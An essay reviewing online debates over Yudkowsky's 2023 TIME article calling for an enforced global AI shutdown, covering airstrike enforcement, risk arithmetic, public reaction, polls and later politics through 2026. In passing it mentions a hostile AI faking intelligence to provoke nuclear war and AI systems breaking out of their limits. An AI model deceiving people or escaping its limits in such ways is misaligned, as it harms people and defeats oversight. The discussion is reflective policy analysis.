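titotal also argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have better things to do. It could spend trillions on alignment research, and it could cut a defiant country off from chips, trade and the internet. Its p(doom) would already be lower than in 2023, so the threat would have less risk left to remove. Larks replied that the world takes murder seriously too, and still needs police who will shoot a suspect who violently resists arrest. Mathers thought this proved too much, since it would justify state violence against any threat whatever, while titotal had given reasons specific to this one. Daniel_Eth hoped that threats would be unnecessary but could imagine a few countries carrying on regardless.

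titotal objected on moral grounds, imagining that Uganda, which has signed no agreement, builds an AI to cure a disease that is killing its people, and that outsiders order it to stop and then bomb it. titotal thought this was wrong even with compensation, and noted that effective altruists had just promised not to do dubious things for good ends, after the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's main funders. RobertM found the case too unlikely to matter, and added that if most people put the extinction risk at 10%, Uganda would be forcing everyone else to play Russian roulette. That comparison works only if a single computing cluster might kill everyone, but the 10% is the risk from AI development as a whole, and titotal considered the risk from any one cluster tiny.

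Finally, titotal worried that a hostile AI could exploit the policy to start a nuclear war. It would only need to fake evidence of hidden clusters in Russia, much as bad intelligence about weapons of mass destruction helped start the Iraq war. Daniel_Eth doubted that an AI able to outwit all of humanity would depend on this trick. RobertM said that humanity would be doomed by then anyway, and that a nuclear war would also do the AI a lot of harm.

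Their replies address the AI but not the false evidence. Yudkowsky's sentence begins "If intelligence says", and intelligence agencies can be wrong even when no AI is involved. Daniel_Eth had acknowledged, in reply to the moral objection, that governments have used false claims about such weapons as a pretext for war.

### How much risk would the threat have to remove?

Commenters often treated p(doom) as the whole disagreement. RobertM thought proposals on this scale could be about right even at 10–20%, and titotal found it highly unlikely that risking nuclear war made sense at 10%. A simple sum shows what else they would have to agree on. The policy is worth its risk if

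p × r > q × L

where p is the extinction risk without the threat, r is the share of that risk the threat removes, q is the added chance of nuclear war, and L is how bad such a war would be compared with extinction.

The figures here are only an illustration. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the coalition ends up bombing a nuclear power, and a 20% chance that this leads to nuclear war, so q is 2%. Let L be 0.3. The right-hand side is then 0.006, and the threat has to remove:

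| Extinction risk (p) | Share the threat must remove (r) |
|---|---|
| 1% | more than 60% |
| 10% | more than 6% |
| 99% | more than about 0.6% |

Someone with a p(doom) of 1% would almost certainly reject the policy. People at 10% and 99% would both accept it if they thought the threat removed a tenth of the risk, and reject it if they thought it removed none. titotal held that the threat would remove almost none of the risk and might increase it, because threatened countries would speed up their AI work and hide it. If that is right, no p(doom) is high enough to justify the threat.

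The result is just as sensitive to q. If q were 20%, someone with a p(doom) of 10% would need the threat to remove more than 60% of the risk. RobertM compared the added danger to that of arming Ukraine, a danger governments had accepted for the sake of other goals. Another EA Forum user, justsaying, thought that bombing Chinese datacenters was nothing like arming Ukraine and would be suicidal. This user asked Bensinger to estimate the chance that such a strike would lead to nuclear war and the share of AI risk the strategy would remove. The argument depends on both estimates, but nobody in the thread gave either.

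L depends on what one values. Someone who counts only people now alive might set L near the share of them the war would kill. Someone who also counts future generations would set it much lower because survivors could rebuild, which is the reasoning in Yudkowsky's deleted tweet. A LessWrong commenter warned against treating nuclear war as a way to reset the risk from AI. The commenter argued that after a war fought over alignment, people would hate the word itself, and survivors would find it harder to cooperate on the next attempt.

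The sum also leaves out some moral objections. It counts a death the coalition causes the same as one it fails to prevent, and it leaves out whether the people bombed had any say in the rules. Mathers added that people who know their p(doom) is far above that of most experts should hesitate to take extreme action on it. He admitted that this applies less to Yudkowsky, who was only advising governments that would also hear from others. One omission favours the threat. Kalish pointed out that NATO members promise to defend one another at the risk of nuclear war, even though such a war would be worse than losing one member. They accept the risk because a credible promise protects all of them, a benefit that a sum about a single crisis leaves out.

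### Predictable and avoidable force

Three years later, after an attack on Sam Altman's home, Yudkowsky (2026) defended the same policy in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* with a better account of force. He wrote that a state's violence differs from a bandit's in that people can predict and avoid it. It comes from a few sources whose rules anyone can learn, and a person who pays their taxes does not get shot. He wanted a ban on superhuman AI to work the same way everywhere, with little or no use of force.

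MIRI had by then written a draft treaty. In Yudkowsky's summary, countries would gather the expensive chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of datacenters and use them only under international supervision. One of the drafters wrote on LessWrong that members would keep access to chips for running existing models, while countries that stayed out would go without or risk having the coalition disrupt their projects. The plan gives countries a reason to join and relies first on the kind of chip restrictions that titotal had preferred to bombs.

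Yudkowsky now used North Korea, with about 50 nuclear weapons, as his example of a country that defies the ban. The United States and China would tell it to shut down its datacenter, or they would destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubted that North Korea would retaliate, because it would not survive doing so. This is an easier case than Russia, his example in 2023, because two great powers act together against a much weaker state. The example is still awkward for Yudkowsky because he cites the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons as proof that the world can restrain a technology without a global tyranny, and North Korea defied those limits without being bombed.

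"Predictable and avoidable" describes a strike on a non-signatory better than "lawful", since a country can heed a warning about a treaty it never signed. But a robber's demand can also be predictable and avoidable, so the coalition would still need some authority that a robber lacks. A commenter from Russia objected that officials there deliberately write laws that everyone will break, so nobody can avoid punishment by obeying. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to states that work well, but his treaty would also have to cover the others.

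In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky also complained that opponents had invented a quotation in which he proposed "nuking datacenters". A commenter replied with a remark from a podcast he had recorded before the TIME article. He had been describing what a winning world might look like, and asked how the United States and China could come to sign a treaty under which both would use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a GPU cluster. Someone then linked to an X post in which Yudkowsky had withdrawn the remark, and the commenter added the retraction. The article did not propose nuclear strikes on datacenters, but people who had heard the podcast had some basis for attributing the idea to him.

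## Did the TIME article's bluntness help or hurt the case for slowing AI?

In the EA Forum thread that jacquesthibs started, Brian Tomasik described two strategies for people worried about AI. They could stay friendly with the AI companies and speed up alignment research, or they could get governments to slow AI everywhere at once, even if this angered the companies. He thought the TIME article helped with the second strategy, and that alarming governments and the public was the most plausible way to slow AI. Only governments could limit the total computing power used for training, for instance. If the alarm led governments to act, the companies would have to comply, however angry they were.

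jacquesthibs leaned towards the first strategy. He expected Yudkowsky's proposal to fail, and to cost safety advocates credibility with people who took alignment seriously but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. He thought a call to accelerate alignment research might spread better than a call for long-term bans.

### The case for saying it outright

One LessWrong commenter liked that Yudkowsky had spelled out how much he thought was needed. Readers of the technology site Hacker News had suspected that the pause letter was a ploy by companies losing the AI race, and the commenter thought the TIME article made it clearer that helping those companies was not the point. Another said that if the article's proposal was the mildest policy Yudkowsky thought would work, he should not soften it at all, because nobody moves the Overton window far in five years "by arguing incrementally inside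 of it".

Others thought quieter methods had already failed. One commenter argued that many people and organisations had deliberately avoided public outreach, so AI researchers had spent years debating a danger no world leader had heard of. Someone replied that this was too strong. Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had been discussing the danger in the press since 2014, and Barack Obama had talked about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with WIRED in 2016. His administration cited MIRI's work that year in a report that concluded general AI was at least decades away. The correction is fair, but it arguably helps the case for bluntness, since it means officials had heard milder warnings and set them aside.

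In an interview published in April 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Yudkowsky what he hoped to achieve, since governments were unlikely to adopt such a treaty. Yudkowsky answered that he had also assumed the idea had no public support, until friends told him that people outside the tech industry often said perhaps nobody should build the technology. He thought it would be undignified not even to try to say what should be done, and he said he had no cleverer plan. By that reasoning, waiting for a more alarming model before speaking out would have been another clever plan, and a dangerous one if, as he argued in TIME, a lab could cross the critical line without noticing.

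Some LessWrong users doubted that the public would listen before something went wrong. One wrote that nobody had cared about nuclear weapons until Hiroshima. Another still saw a reason to speak early, because if something frightening happened, people would remember who had warned them and who had mocked the warning.

Users also disagreed about whether the article was a gamble. One thought that someone who expects doom by default should try unusual moves with unpredictable results. This user was also annoyed on behalf of other alignment teams, whose work the article might make harder. Another saw the article only as an attempt to tell people nearly the whole truth, now that "allegedly clever 4-dimensional chess has turned out stupid". The case for honesty is the same whether p(doom) is 10% or 99%, but a gamble makes much more sense at 99% because there is less to lose if it goes badly.

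NickLaing questioned the assumption that extreme arguments put people off a cause. He wrote that the little evidence available suggests such arguments can make a cause more visible and raise support for its moderate groups, which social movement researchers call a radical flank effect. He also thought AI risk was so little known that almost any publicity helped, though he expected that to change within months or years. ThomasW added that damage to Yudkowsky's credibility need not damage everyone else's, because so many public figures were now talking about the danger.

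### What critics thought it would cost

The harshest report came from a LessWrong commenter, who said the prevailing view inside a leading AI lab was that Yudkowsky "came off as an unhinged lunatic". The commenter thought the real disagreement was about p(doom), and that the bombing passage had drawn attention away from it. This account is second-hand and covers one unnamed lab. Another user wrote that many people in machine learning hated anything connected with Yudkowsky, MIRI or LessWrong, which suggests that relations were bad before the article.

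On the EA Forum, TeddyW, who works on AI, objected to Yudkowsky's claim that many researchers expected a catastrophe but carried on. TeddyW said that developers did not believe the prediction and worked on AI because they thought it would do good. Bensinger said he knew from experience that many people in the field did think AI was likely to kill everyone. Linch had often talked to people at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind who put the risk between 0.1% and 10%, but could not recall meeting anyone working on advanced AI who put it above 50%. The figures in surveys of researchers at the main conferences were often below 10% too.

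Judging by the thread, TeddyW had the stronger case on the facts. But Linch did not see much moral difference between a 5% and a 50% chance of killing everyone, and NickLaing thought that even 0.1% should make people consider stopping. Yudkowsky could have made nearly the same accusation with the lower figures, and it would have been harder to deny.

Critics also objected to Yudkowsky's certainty. One LessWrong commenter said that no argument was rigorous enough to justify saying "everyone will die" without expressing doubt. Another user asked whether the commenter would hold tech companies to the same standard when they talked as if everyone would survive, but then agreed that Yudkowsky should have expressed some uncertainty.

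The same critic picked out a passage in which Yudkowsky described "the insider conversation" as a parent's grief at seeing a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking she would never grow up. The critic said this was the view of one insider's partner, and that the insider was at the extreme end of the field. Yudkowsky's defender had felt the same about their own daughter for two years, and guessed that most people building advanced AI saw a serious chance of extinction, perhaps 5% or more. That may well be right, but a parent who sees a 5% risk does not usually talk as if the child is going to die, so the passage was misleading about the field even though it was honest about one family.

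Tomasik worried that if AI kept advancing and nothing very bad happened for a few years, the public might decide that the doomsayers had overreacted, and the next alarm would be harder to raise. titotal expected people to dismiss everyone in the movement as luddites and fearmongers.

A few years without a catastrophe should count as only weak evidence about whether an estimate of AI risk was right. Someone who puts the risk at 10% over ten years, spread evenly, should still expect about a 97% chance of getting through the first three. But Yudkowsky had written with near-certainty and given no date, which protected him from being proved wrong and made it hard for readers to know when to start doubting him.

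### Four friends and a press briefing

The EA Forum user lilly tried to find out how ordinary readers would react. She sent the article to four friends whom she considered smart and reasonable, none of whom worked on AI, belonged to the effective altruism movement or lived in the San Francisco Bay Area:

- One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but trusted that experts took the possibility seriously and favoured slowing development drastically.
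- Another found the mix of power, speed and poor understanding dangerous and wanted safeguards. This friend thought the article overwrought, and compared the claim that an AI would want people's atoms to Descartes' argument for the existence of God.
- The third felt as unqualified to disagree with Yudkowsky as an anti-vaxxer arguing with a virologist, and thought it obvious that developers should slow down.
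- The last found the tone a little over the top and still expected AI to make the world better, but agreed that there should be more safeguards.

lilly said herself that her friends did not represent TIME's readers. They also knew who was asking, although she doubted that this had much effect. The test does count against the idea that the article would simply repel people. But in her summary nobody endorsed a permanent worldwide shutdown, and what the four wanted was closer to the pause letter. Two of them also noticed missing steps in the argument, which was the critics' complaint.

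Other evidence was even weaker. jacquesthibs posted links to 19 critical tweets, but lilly replied that when she sorted tweets about the article by date, the negative ones seemed to be a minority. A LessWrong commenter said that Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of the AI industry, had shared criticism of the article on LinkedIn and drawn hundreds of reactions, with much of the attention on the airstrikes. At the White House briefing, the press secretary made no commitments in her answer, and Greg_Colbourn compared the laughter there to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which officials ignore an approaching comet.

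jacquesthibs became more hopeful on March 31, partly because Jeff Bezos had started following Yudkowsky on Twitter. He thought this might bring rich people's money into alignment research. Following an account shows only curiosity, though. That September Amazon, the company Bezos founded, announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which works on safety but also builds some of the most powerful models.

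Polls were better evidence of what the public thought, although they did not measure reactions to the article. Rethink Priorities, a research group, surveyed American adults in mid-April 2023 and estimated that 51% would support a pause on some large-scale AI research and 25% would oppose it. This fits what Yudkowsky's friends had told him. But people who support a pause in a survey may not have read about it, and may not accept what enforcing it would take.

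### A bet on the damage

Someone in the LessWrong thread linked to a prediction market on Manifold, where users bet mostly play money on future events. In *Manifold Creator*, tailcalled, who created the market, had asked whether the article and the pause letter would marginalise safety concerns among people building more capable AI. The market has since resolved with its probability at 3%, which suggests the answer was "no". Another of tailcalled's markets, on whether TIME would retract or denounce the article within two weeks, ended at 1%.

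Only 26 people traded in the first market, and "marginalise" leaves a lot to judgement, but later events support the answer. At the end of May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #14* that "no one laughed" when a reporter raised the subject at the White House this time.

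So the article did not make extinction risk a taboo subject among the people running the labs. It may still have made some researchers less willing to listen to Yudkowsky, which the prediction market did not cover. One LessWrong commenter thought the article might be worth publishing for the sake of honesty, even if the market resolved "yes".

### Public opinion and Congress in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky stayed blunt. In September 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that became a New York Times bestseller. It had room for the reasoning that the TIME article mostly left out, so it was a better test of whether the public would accept the argument. Its sales show that people wanted to read it, but not how many changed their minds.

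By autumn 2026 most Americans were worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. So far the public has not treated the warnings of 2023 as a false alarm.

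In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which was also much closer to Yudkowsky's position than to a six-month pause. Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. LessWrong's topic page *AI Development Pause* lists the bill's announcement almost directly above a copy of the TIME article. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

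People who favoured bluntness could fairly say that ideas like Yudkowsky's had entered ordinary politics, but it is much harder to show that the TIME article put them there. More people already supported a pause than opposed it in April 2023, and the later polls do not separate people who read the article from people who didn't. Over the next three years, Americans also used much more capable AI, and OpenAI twice paused some of its training after its own systems broke out of their limits.

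Insiders gave warnings too. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) called this the first AI warning to go truly mainstream, and reported that Anthropic's head of alignment had endorsed part of it and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. A second Fortune article (2026) counted at least five notable safety resignations or mass statements from the leading labs since 2023. One objection to Yudkowsky was that he was an ignorant outsider, which is hard to say of someone who has just left a lab.

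Many people also dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points to worries about jobs, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and cites an NBC News poll in which AI had a worse net rating among voters than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Some of those voters would presumably support a ban without having heard of Yudkowsky. The article may still have helped by giving later advocates a clear position to build on or by making theirs look moderate, but the polls can't show whether it did.

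### Do extinction warnings invite violence?

Wil Perkins, who had objected to showing the article to outsiders, predicted on March 30, 2023, that pushing such an extreme message would lead to terrorism against computing clusters or people working on AI. He said this could discredit AI safety and perhaps effective altruism as a whole. Daniel_Eth thought this prediction was overconfident. He accepted that the message probably made AI workers somewhat less safe, but said that people must still be able to discuss serious dangers. He argued that left-wing criticism of the rich presumably puts rich people at some risk too, and that this is not a good reason to silence it.

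On April 10, 2026, someone firebombed Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police accused a man from Texas, and by June they were looking for a woman they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). At his court appearance on July 8, a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing and new details emerged about his mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). That hearing comes before any trial, so no court had yet decided whether he did it or why.

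Perkins correctly predicted that someone would attack a person involved in AI, but he gave no deadline. He also predicted what would cause the attack, and one attack three years later cannot confirm that. Approval of people who attack executives extends well beyond those who worry about extinction. Transformer cites the journalist Brian Merchant, who connects this approval to anger at AI billionaires who answer to almost nobody. The polls and the bill in Congress suggest that the attack had not discredited the case for slowing AI by the autumn.

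Someone who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone may come to see violence as self-defence, and a LessWrong commenter wrote in 2023 that violence might be rational for a person who thought doom was close. The usual reply is that the people giving the warnings have consistently condemned violence. Yudkowsky did so in 2023 and again after the attack, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Kalish argued that condemning violence is consistent with supporting airstrikes by governments, because a credible threat from a legitimate state might work, while terrorism would probably backfire. Another commenter cited research that found nonviolent campaigns about twice as effective as violent ones.

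Their condemnation of violence is a good answer to the charge of incitement. The warnings may still add risk, since an unstable reader can accept the prediction and ignore the condemnation. But this is true of anyone who says AI might kill everyone, including Altman, who signed the statement of May 2023. A calmer tone would reduce the risk only a little, because most of it comes from the claim itself. Yudkowsky could easily have spoken against private violence in the TIME article, where he discussed bombing datacenters. Instead, he wrote his first note on lawful force the next day, when many people had already read the article.
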